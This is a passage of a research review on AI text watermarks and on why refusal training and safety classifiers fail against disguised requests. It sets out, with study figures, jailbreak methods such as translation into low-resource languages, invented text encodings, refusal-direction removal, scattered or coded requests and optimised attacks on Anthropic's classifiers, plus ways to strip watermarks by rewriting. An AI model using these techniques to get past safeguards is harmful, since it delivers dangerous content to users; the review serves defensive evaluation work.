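Gumma and colleagues compared SemField with 12 other watermarks, using 500 news texts, three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and OPT-1.3B) and four paraphrasers. Pegasus and Parrot reword one sentence at a time, while Dipper and Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger language model, rewrite whole documents. At a 1% false positive rate, the two versions of SemField had mean true positive rates of 88.2% to 90.4%, compared with 78.0% to 81.7% for the best of the other watermarks on each model.

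These means cover five conditions, including unaltered text, so they overstate how well the watermarks withstand a determined rewriter. The table shows some of the conditions separately. Qwen3.8-27B produced the full rewrites and was told to avoid the original words and phrases where possible. SAMark is the strongest of the other watermarks against these rewrites.

| Watermark | Qwen3-1.7B, no attack | Qwen3-1.7B, Dipper | Qwen3-1.7B, full rewrite | OPT-1.3B, full rewrite |
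|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 45.4% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| SemStamp | 98.2% | 31.0% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 69.5% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| SemField | 97.2% | 87.6% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| SemField-PL | 99.6% | 85.8% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

On the Qwen3 texts, SemStamp did slightly worse than the green list after a full rewrite, so moving the signal to sentence meanings is not enough by itself. AliMark, SAMark and SemField did much better, and none of them ties a sentence's mark to the sentence before it.

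The thresholds in this comparison are unreliable because a 1% false positive rate on 500 human texts depends on just five of them. SemField's lead over SAMark on OPT-1.3B looks negligible here, but when Gumma and colleagues set the thresholds on 10,000 other texts, SemField-PL caught 69% to 78% of the fully rewritten texts across the three models, while SAMark caught 44% to 47%.

Most of the remaining misses fall just below the detection threshold. On OPT-1.3B, a full rewrite lowered SemField-PL's average score from 4.61 to 3.25, not far above the threshold. A stronger watermark would keep scores further above it, but requires more computing time or lowers text quality. In a trial with 100 texts, doubling the number of candidates to 128 raised detection after a full rewrite from 71% to 80%. Making the candidates more varied raised it to 92% in another test, but perplexity increased fivefold,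 and Gumma and colleagues warn that the chosen sentences can be awkward and unnatural.

They did not test translation, summaries or repeated rewriting. None of the paraphrasers used the embedding model to choose between rewrites. Models with fewer than two billion parameters wrote all the texts, which were English continuations of news articles. The results are good evidence that the mark can survive one thorough English paraphrase, but they are weak evidence about answers from a large chatbot.

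### Marking words by their meaning

A scheme can also mark single tokens and still use their meaning. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts a model's vocabulary into four clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. At each step, the key and the clusters of the last few tokens seed a random draw, which either picks a cluster for the next token or leaves that position out of the detector's count. Averaged over these draws, every token keeps its original probability. The detector repeats the draws using a smaller language model and counts how often the text's tokens fall in the chosen clusters. A synonym is often in the same cluster as the word it replaces, and then the swap changes neither the count nor the later draws.

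Ai and He set Dipper to reword 60% of each text. In their results table, PASA's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 59.0% without reordering and 53.8% with heavy reordering, compared with 47.5% and 31.0% for the green list. The paper's text instead gives 55.8% and 58.8% for PASA, so it is unclear whether reordering hurts PASA. Ai and He acknowledge that very strong rewriting may defeat it and that short texts provide too little evidence.

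Translation replaces nearly every word, so a watermark can only survive it if a word and its translation carry similar signals. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes Dual-Embedding Watermarking, which aims to meet this condition. The program computes one embedding for the last three tokens and another for each candidate token, and scrambles both with secret random matrices. It then raises or lowers the candidate's score according to how well the two scrambled embeddings align. Similar words in similar contexts get similar adjustments, and the context encoder is multilingual.

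Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate watermarked English texts by Llama-3.2-3B. With a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the detector recognised 52.1% of the texts after translation into German and 29.9% after translation into French. Detection of the green list and SynthID-Text watermarks was below 3% in both languages. The embeddings of the context and the candidate token both matter. When they removed the meaning of either one from a weaker version of the watermark, detection in German fell from 43.8% to below 5%.

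These rates look better than they are because the researchers set the threshold on English text only. At the threshold for 5% false positives in English, the detector flagged 90.4% of the marked German translations. But its AUROC in German, measured against unmarked German translations, was only 75.6%. For both figures to be right, the detector must also flag at least 16% of unmarked German translations at that threshold. Schäfer and colleagues warn that the false positive rates may not hold after translation.

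The method's performance also depends heavily on the model. At the weaker setting, German detection was 43.8% for Llama-3.2-3B but only 3.9% for Gemma-7B and 5.6% for Falcon-7B. Using Llama's token embeddings raised German detection to about 50% for both Gemma and Falcon, but changed the French results less.

### Text with little room for choice

Like a word-level watermark, a semantic one needs room for choice, but its options must also differ in meaning. Ai and He prove a version of this requirement. Suppose that an attacker may replace a text with any other text in the same class, where a class contains texts with the same meaning. Suppose also that the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and that the false positive rate must not exceed α. Then the lowest possible miss rate is

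Σₖ max(*P*ₖ − α, 0),

where *P*ₖ is the probability that the model's output belongs to class *k*.

With α at 1% and 100 equally likely classes, the sum is zero, so a detector could in principle catch every marked text. With 50 equally likely classes, each has a probability of 2%, and the detector must miss at least half of the marked texts. If the model has only one meaning to express, the detector must miss at least 99%.

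Translations come close to that last case, since a good translator has little freedom over what to say. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, sampled 100 good outputs for each of several tasks. The average similarity between two outputs' embeddings was 0.97 for translation, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0.59 for open-ended writing. Most good translations therefore fall in the same SemStamp region. If that region is forbidden, the program must output either a worse translation or an unmarked one.

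When a model translated German paragraphs into English, SemStamp's detector recognised 30% of the watermarked translations at a 1% false positive rate. The detector for a later version of SemStamp, which uses clusters, recognised 1%. Nobody had paraphrased these translations, so the watermark was already weak when the model wrote them.

Le and colleagues propose a remedy called SeqMark, which samples 50 likely outputs and subtracts their average embedding from each candidate, so that small differences between good translations determine the region. Detection on the same task rose to 100%. However, a paraphrase easily changes these differences, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that a strong paraphraser could evade the mark. The detector also has to rerun the model to reproduce the same samples, although a trained substitute avoids this step with some loss of accuracy.

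### Summary and re-expansion

Someone can reduce an essay to its main points and have another model write it out again. This is a serious threat to a watermark that lies in which of many possible sentences the program kept. The prompt largely fixes the topic, so the topic can carry little of the mark. A summary drops much of the detail that does carry it, and the second model adds unmarked detail in its place.

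The closest evidence comes from DenMark, a semantic watermark by Ma and colleagues for diffusion language models. These models start from a masked text and fill in the words in a flexible order. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini compressed, reworded and expanded the marked texts. Of these sentence-level attacks, expansion reduced detection the most. For LLaDA-8B's answers to financial questions, the detector identified 99% of marked texts before any attack, 82% after rewording and 68% after expansion, at a 1% false positive rate.

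SemField's own tests suggest the same. When Gumma and colleagues deleted 80% of the sentences at random, SemField-PL's detector still recognised 79% to 84% of the texts, because the remaining sentences all leaned in the direction it tests for. When they added unrelated sentences until these made up 80% of the text, it recognised only 21% to 29%. Compressing a text and then expanding it would do both kinds of damage and also alter the remaining sentences.

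### An attacker who knows the embedding model

SemField's key is secret, but the encoder used in the experiments is public, so an attacker can estimate how much a rewrite lowers the score. If *c* is the cosine similarity between *A* before and after a rewrite, the rewrite multiplies the expected score by about *c*. The fall from 4.61 to 3.25 on OPT-1.3B corresponds to a *c* of about 0.70, and a *c* of about 0.6 would bring the average down to the threshold. An attacker with the encoder can compute *c* for many rewrites and keep the one with the lowest *c* that still reads well. Without the encoder, an attacker could still let the text drift through a long random walk of small edits.

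Another weakness of the basic version of SemField is that it pushes every document in the same direction, so someone with enough marked texts might be able to estimate that direction, much as an observer can learn Unigram's fixed list.

Gumma and colleagues did not test these attacks. Schäfer and colleagues tested whether an attacker who had studied 2,000 marked outputs could forge their watermark. The detector accepted only 2.5% of the forgeries at a 1% false positive rate. But the attack was designed for watermarks based on word patterns, and they say that attacks aimed at the secret projection have not yet been tested.

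### Searching a record of past outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Dipper, also proposed searching stored outputs. The system finds the stored output most similar to the suspect text and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. With a database of 15 million outputs, it recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, at a 1% false positive rate.

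Retrieval has an advantage over a watermark because it compares the suspect text with the original. Any names, numbers and unusual details that the paraphraser kept count as evidence, even if they carried no watermark. The method works less well for short or predictable outputs, because two people can easily write the same sentence independently.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) later paraphrased texts several times in a row, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, and found that retrieval missed many more of them. Recent watermark studies rarely include retrieval, and it is not among the 12 methods in the SemField comparison. Schäfer and colleagues also left out WaterPool, a hybrid that stores each output's embedding with a private key, because their test platform could not store and search past outputs. There is therefore little published evidence on how well retrieval would work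 against a 2026 rewriter.

A larger database also makes false positives more likely. Suppose that each stored output has the same small, independent chance of resembling an innocent text closely enough to count as a match. With 15 million outputs, that chance must be below about seven in ten billion to keep the false positive rate at 1%. With 15 billion outputs, it must be a thousand times smaller. The provider would have to require a closer match, and so would miss more paraphrases.

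Storage is probably affordable for a large company. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about three kilobytes, so a provider that generates a billion outputs a day would need about three terabytes of new storage a day, or 1.1 petabytes a year. Storing the full texts too would take more space.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the record would include answers about illnesses, debts and legal disputes. The record would be useful only while the provider kept it, so deleting a conversation at a user's request would also remove the evidence. Storing only embeddings offers limited protection. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that 92% of 32-token texts could be reconstructed exactly from their embeddings. An outsider could also submit guesses to the search service to find out whether the chatbot had given someone a particular answer.

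Each provider can search only its own outputs. A school that wants to check an essay would need every major provider to keep records and answer queries, and a student who runs an open model at home leaves no record with any of them. Watermarks also depend on providers' cooperation, but they don't require a database. Gumma and colleagues note that Anthropic, like Google, says it watermarks its outputs.

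Checking a text against many providers' keys also raises the chance of a false alarm. Gumma and colleagues simulated 100 providers, each with its own SemField-PL key, and found that a text marked with one key triggered each of the other keys' detectors about 1% of the time. If such errors were independent, a human-written text checked against all 100 keys would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.01% per detector, or a threshold of about 3.9 for SemField-PL. After a full rewrite, the marked texts in their experiment had average scores of 3.2 to 3.4, so most would escape detection.

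## Why do models refuse a request in one form and answer it in another?

Watermarks and stored outputs help identify a text after a model has written it, while refusal training is meant to stop the model from writing certain texts. Developers mostly train refusals on requests in ordinary language, much of it English, and what the model learns may not carry over to requests in other forms.

### How developers train refusal

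A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection in many languages and notations. At that stage it will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers then train it to refuse, usually in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

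Both methods teach by example, so the model has to generalise from the cases it has seen. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, proposes two reasons why this can fail. The first is competing objectives: developers also train the model to follow instructions, and an attacker can phrase a request so that refusing it would break an innocent-looking instruction. The second is mismatched generalisation: the model learned its abilities from a vast range of text but its refusals from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. It can therefore read some forms of input that its safety training never covered, and may answer a harmful request written in one of them.

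If this is right, changing a request's form should weaken a model's refusals more than its skill at ordinary tasks. This prediction is hard to test with natural languages because each appears in the training data to some unknown extent.

### An experiment with artificial forms

Li, Sovrano and colleagues avoided this problem by using rules that turn text into forms outside ordinary language. Models cannot read such text at first. An unmodified GPT-4.1 mini got every transformed exam question wrong and gave no harmful answers. The researchers therefore had to teach the models each form. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 mini. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, they put worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged.

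Each model then received the same items in plain English and in the new form. Three standard tests measured its skill: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Requests from AdvBench, a common collection of harmful instructions, tested whether it refused. Two judge models rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as harmful only if both gave it at least 3.

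The adapted GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its accuracy in the new form, scoring 9.7 points lower on MMLU and slightly higher on the other two tests, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, although none of its test scores changed by more than 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12.0%.

Exam questions differ from harmful requests in more than harmfulness. For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues rewrote 100 AdvBench requests into harmless ones with a similar subject, length and structure. They gave these to four of the models and checked by hand how many requests the models fulfilled.

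| Model | Harmless requests fulfilled, plain English | Harmless requests fulfilled, new form | Harmful answers, plain English | Harmful answers, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.3% | 85.0% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3% | 83.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 98.3% | 13.3% | 74.3% |

This comparison also helps to explain an odd result for Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.0% to 4.7% in the new form, yet it still fulfilled most of the harmless requests. It could apparently interpret the new form well enough to follow an instruction, but not well enough to work through a mathematics problem. Mistral-7B is also an exception, because it gave harmful answers to 80.3% of the requests in plain English and 78.0% in the new form. It refused so rarely in plain English that the new form could not reduce its refusals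 much, so its result is not evidence against the hypothesis.

Each of these percentages is based on 100 requests. That is enough to establish a rise of 40 or 60 points, but Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. Li and colleagues enlarged the set to 300 requests for three models and found similar gaps, but the extra requests were machine-made rewordings of the first 100, so they add little independent evidence. HarmBench, a separate collection, is a better check. There the harmful rate rose from 20% to 67% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 1% to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's rise was only about half as large as on AdvBench. Model size made little difference. On AdvBench, Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers to 11% of requests in plain English and 67% in the new form, while the figures for Llama3-70B were 2% and 63%.

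Other trained behaviour weakened too. In one test, the evidence did not support choosing either of two people, and the right response was to say so. Gemini 3 Flash picked the stereotyped answer 2.0% of the time in plain English and 15.7% of the time in the new form.

### Did the adaptation itself weaken safety?

In the main experiment, 10% of the examples that taught each model the new form were harmful requests with harmful answers, so Li and colleagues had partly trained the models to do what they then measured. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety more generally. This seems to have happened to some extent with GPT-4.1 mini, whose rate of harmful answers in plain English rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 13.3% after it.

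Further runs with Llama3-8B help to separate these effects:

| What Llama3-8B learned from | Harmful answers, plain English | Harmful answers, new form |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless examples only | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Harmless examples, with refusals in plain English | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| Harmless examples, with refusals in the new form | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmless examples, with harmful answers in the new form | 3.7% | 67.7% |

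The harmful examples account for about 27 points of the 67.7%. The remaining 40 points appeared even when the model had seen nothing harmful in the new form. A general weakening of refusals cannot explain them, because the model still refused almost all harmful requests in plain English.

The two rows with refusals are the study's best evidence for mismatched generalisation. Showing the model refusals in plain English made almost no difference, but showing it the same refusals in the new form removed most of the failures. Its scores on the ordinary tests barely changed in either case.

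But this control covers only one small model. The main figures for GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Claude come from prompts that include harmful examples. Li and colleagues report a similar trend when the prompts contain only harmless examples, but acknowledge that their main results for the prompted models do not fully separate the two effects. The 74.3% and 43.0% are best read as the combined effect of teaching a model a new form and showing it complying in that form.

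### Translation into 78 languages

An attacker who translates a request doesn't have to teach the model the language, because the model has already learned some of it. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It defines a model's bypass rate as the share of requests handled safely in English that draw an unsafe answer in translation. The mean bypass rate was 21.9% for the most robust model and 44.4% for the least robust.

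Some other recent studies report much lower success rates. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Single translated requests were ineffective, and only longer conversations did better. In a small test, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five languages, and to none of 75 prompts in English.

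That paper contrasts its 9.3% with the 79% reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), and describes the drop as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. There has probably been progress, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the 79% is the share of requests that worked in at least one of several languages, while the 9.3% is a rate per answer. Open models still show a clear gap between English and other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts got harmful answers from Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals.

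Migone found that the bypasses cluster in certain language families, which are broadly the same across models. Welo Data (2026), a language-data company that published an earlier version of the research, named the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families as the worst affected. This pattern doesn't establish that safety training covers these languages least, because machine translation also tends to be worst where there is least data, and Migone found that the shared ordering of the families is confounded with garbled translations. A model might miss the harmful purpose of a garbled request but still pick up enough key words to give a harmful answer. The translation might also lose the harmful part altogether, which would make the model look safer than it is.

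Garbling cannot easily explain why models given the same translations differ, and Migone reports that these differences persist under every control. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They found that overall translation quality was only weakly related to how much more dangerous a prompt became in a given language, although severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, produced many of the most extreme cases.

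The ranking of models by bypass rate is unstable, which limits its use to a buyer choosing the safest one. Migone calculated the rates under three schemes for selecting the requests that count as safe in English. All three aim to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, yet nine of the ten models changed rank.

A model's bypass rate, the share of the requests it refuses in English that it answers in translation, can make a safer model look worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 50 blatant requests and 50 subtle ones. Model A refuses all 100 in English but answers 5 of the blatant ones and 25 of the subtle ones in translation, so its bypass rate is 30%. Model B refuses only the blatant ones in English and answers 10 of them in translation, so its rate is 20%. On the 50 blatant requests, which both models refused in English, A's rate is 10% and B's is 20%. A's overall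 rate is higher because it also includes the subtle requests, which B answered even in English.

### Does the model recognise the request?

A model might answer a translated request because it does not detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and still not refuse. Failure to understand the request is a poor explanation, because a model that cannot understand a request can rarely answer it usefully. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, found that apparent safety often reflected a failure to engage with the request.

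But a model needs only a rough understanding of a request to give a harmful answer. When Li and colleagues added heavy noise of one kind to their transformed text, Llama3-8B's scores on the ordinary tests fell almost to zero, but it still gave harmful answers to 45% of the AdvBench requests. In a human check, 44% of the answers were at least partly relevant to the request, so the judges had not simply mistaken gibberish for harm.

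Researchers can examine the question more directly in open models, whose internal states they can read and change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, recorded these states while models read harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. Each state is a long list of numbers. For each language, they calculated

*r* = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests).

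The result, *r*, is called the refusal direction. Removing the part of each state that lies along *r* stops the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding *r* makes refusal more likely.

The refusal direction calculated from English worked in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as widely, and removing any of them raised compliance with harmful requests to about 90% or more in all the languages where the models normally refuse. The models therefore seem to share one refusal mechanism across these languages. Before any direction was removed, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

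Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how poorly a model separates harmful from harmless requests in some languages. The direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, *r*, was roughly parallel across languages, but outside English the two groups often lay close together. Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers and the model refuses when the first is above 2. In English, harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 1), so *r* is (4, 0) and the model refuses most harmful requests. In another language, the averages are (1, 3) and (0, 3). There *r* is (1, 0), which points the same way, but the first number for a typical harmful request is below 2, so the model answers it.

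In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three languages that have less data than most of the original 14. The separation score in the table runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean that harmful and harmless requests form more distinct groups.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance after adding the English direction | Separation score |
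|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Compliance is higher where the separation is poorer, as expected from Wang and colleagues' explanation. Adding the English direction also restored many refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model can refuse in those languages when the signal is strong enough. This would be a crude defence, because it makes the model more likely to refuse any request.

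Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik themselves did not work reliably. Compliance in these languages starts so high that removing a direction has little room to raise it further. Ivanova therefore measures the share of the remaining room that a removal uses up:

Δ = (*c*after − *c*before) / (1 − *c*before),

where *c* is the compliance rate. Removing the English direction took Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, so Δ is about 0.99. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 0.88 to 0.72, so Δ is about −1.3. The shared mechanism is therefore easy to find only from languages in which the model already refuses fairly often.

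These results come from one model, and the figures for Bashkir and Tajik should be read with caution. Ivanova counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, including confused ones. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse 24% of the requests but gave a harmful answer to only 16%. Ivanova also checked the Bashkir and Tajik translations using related languages (Russian, Turkish and Farsi), so some errors may remain.

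On balance, the evidence suggests that these models understand enough of a translated request to act on it but register its harmfulness too weakly. Karne found that the internal signal of harm also faded within English as the wording became less explicit. Other changes of form may work differently. *Minionese*, a benchmark covering 18 languages, found that each type of change produced a distinct pattern of vulnerability. For example, the effect of writing a language in a different alphabet depended on the script, while mixing languages remained effective even for the languages with the least data.

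An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that models are weak at recognising harmful requests in artificial forms. Two models had to write out each request in plain English before answering it. Llama3-8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and Gemma-7B's fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, close to its 17.7% for requests that arrived in plain English. The models could work out what the requests meant, and often refused once they had written them in plain English.

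### What helps refusals carry over

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse requests in the forms an attacker might use. In Li and colleagues' control experiment, this reduced Llama3-8B's harmful rate from 40.3% to 8.3%. Developers can at least try to cover the limited number of languages, but this training is less useful against artificial forms in general because an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

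The main obstacle is a lack of good data. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes one way to produce it for African languages. The researchers had Grok 3 write refusals to unsafe prompts and normal answers to safe ones, all in English, and then machine-translated everything. Human annotators corrected the translations, and reviewers checked that each refusal still read as a refusal. Without these checks, a model trained on garbled requests might learn to refuse bad translations instead of harmful content. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, reports that a method called Soteria substantially reduced unsafe answers in languages with much, moderate and little data.

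General improvements to a model do not close the gap by themselves. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read both images and text, and found that newer and larger Qwen models were safer overall but improved more in languages with plenty of data. Developers also have to check that a model hasn't become safer just by refusing more of everything, which is why *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones.

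Having the model reason about a request before answering it is a more general remedy, because developers do not need to foresee the form a request will take. In a simple version, the model first restates the request in plain English. This helps only if the model can read the original form well enough to restate it faithfully, and Li and colleagues tested it only on two small open models that they had trained to restate requests.

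Evidence from commercial models is mixed on whether reasoning helps them refuse. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.3 Instant, which complied with only 1% of the harmful requests in the new form. In 70% of cases it dropped the new form and refused in ordinary English. Claude 4 Sonnet refused about 85% of the requests. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning and the providers' own filters both contributed, but an outsider cannot tell how much each did. Gemini 3 Flash still gave harmful answers to 43% of the requests, even though it, like Claude, ran with its provider's default reasoning settings.

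## Can filters around a model recognise disguised content?

A filter checks text separately from the model it protects, so it can block a request that the model would have answered. This helps because models refuse unevenly across languages and other forms of text. But if an attacker disguises a request in a way that the model can interpret and the filter can't, the filter will let it through.

### From word lists to written rules

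The simplest filters search for listed words. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) explains that encoding defeats these filters because they check only the encoded characters, while a model often recovers the meaning as it processes the text. Keyword filters also make errors on undisguised text, since a chemistry lesson and a request for a poison may use the same words.

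Developers next trained classifiers on examples of harmful and harmless text. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. A classifier can recognise wording that nobody thought to list, but it needs many varied examples, including disguised text.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to generate training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which kinds of content are allowed. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. With help from its model Claude, Anthropic wrote many prompts and answers of each kind, translated them into other languages and restyled them to resemble known jailbreaks. It then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, along with harmless queries from a contractor. Because a harmful prompt keeps its label when it is translated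 or restyled, this training directly teaches the classifiers to recognise harmful content despite such changes, at least for the transformations Anthropic included.

In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Human attackers provided a harder test. Anthropic was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 participants failed to find one for an early prototype, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested an improved version in a week-long public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Ciphers and innocent-sounding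 substitutes for harmful words were among the most successful methods. Conditions favoured the attackers, because they got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the challenge.

### Judging the answer beside the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses in this design. An attacker can scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so that no single part looks harmful to the input classifier, and have the model reassemble them. An attacker can also have the model write an answer that can be understood only alongside the request, such as one that uses innocent names defined in the request. The output classifier never receives the request, so it can't tell what the names stand for.

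Their remedy is an exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer together with the request, in batches as the model writes, so it can stop the model partway through. This helps with scattered content because the model has to put the parts together to answer, and the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. It also helps with coded answers because the request usually contains the key to the code.

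The researchers made the exchange classifier by giving their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer as well as the input. They didn't need a new training method, so the improvement came largely from the extra information. However, the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now processed every answer.

Paid red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

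The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The small number of vulnerabilities is a bigger problem. If both systems were equally robust and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

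### Screening all traffic cheaply

A cascade reduces the compute needed by using two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange, and the second is more accurate and checks only the exchanges that the first flags. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because it only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse any.

In the first version of the cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the accurate one and passed on about 10% of the traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the accurate classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that, so further savings had to come mainly from that stage.

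Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which reads the numbers that the protected model has already computed. At each token *t*, the probe calculates a score

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*,

where *h*ₜ is a list of the model's internal numbers at that token, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. In an example based on an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

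Single tokens can produce misleadingly high scores, so training uses the average over the last 16 tokens. For example, suppose the window is four tokens and the probe flags any average above 0. Scores of −3, −3, 6 and −3 average −0.75, so the probe doesn't flag the text despite the one high score. Scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, so it does. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, so it stores only one number between tokens.

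Each training label also covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat ordinary openings as suspicious. The researchers therefore weight each token's error in proportion to exp(*s*ₜ/τ), where *s*ₜ is the smoothed score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If an exchange had two tokens with smoothed scores of −2 and 3, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe is then penalised little for giving the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score, but heavily for one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

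The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system judges these exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

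| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Under the same assumptions as before, chance alone would produce a difference this large in their favour about one time in 20. This is better evidence than the first comparison, although the guarded models, questions and bounties varied.

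Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. How many of the remaining refusals are mistakes depends on how rare harmful requests are.

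### How the newer filters hold up

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. A failed search by one group is weak evidence that none exists. The paid programme had also found none for the two-stage cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme then found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, report that an automated search produced attacks that evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. Most of the other jailbreaks they tried almost never evaded it. The classifier thus stops most known disguises, but not an attacker who can optimise against it.

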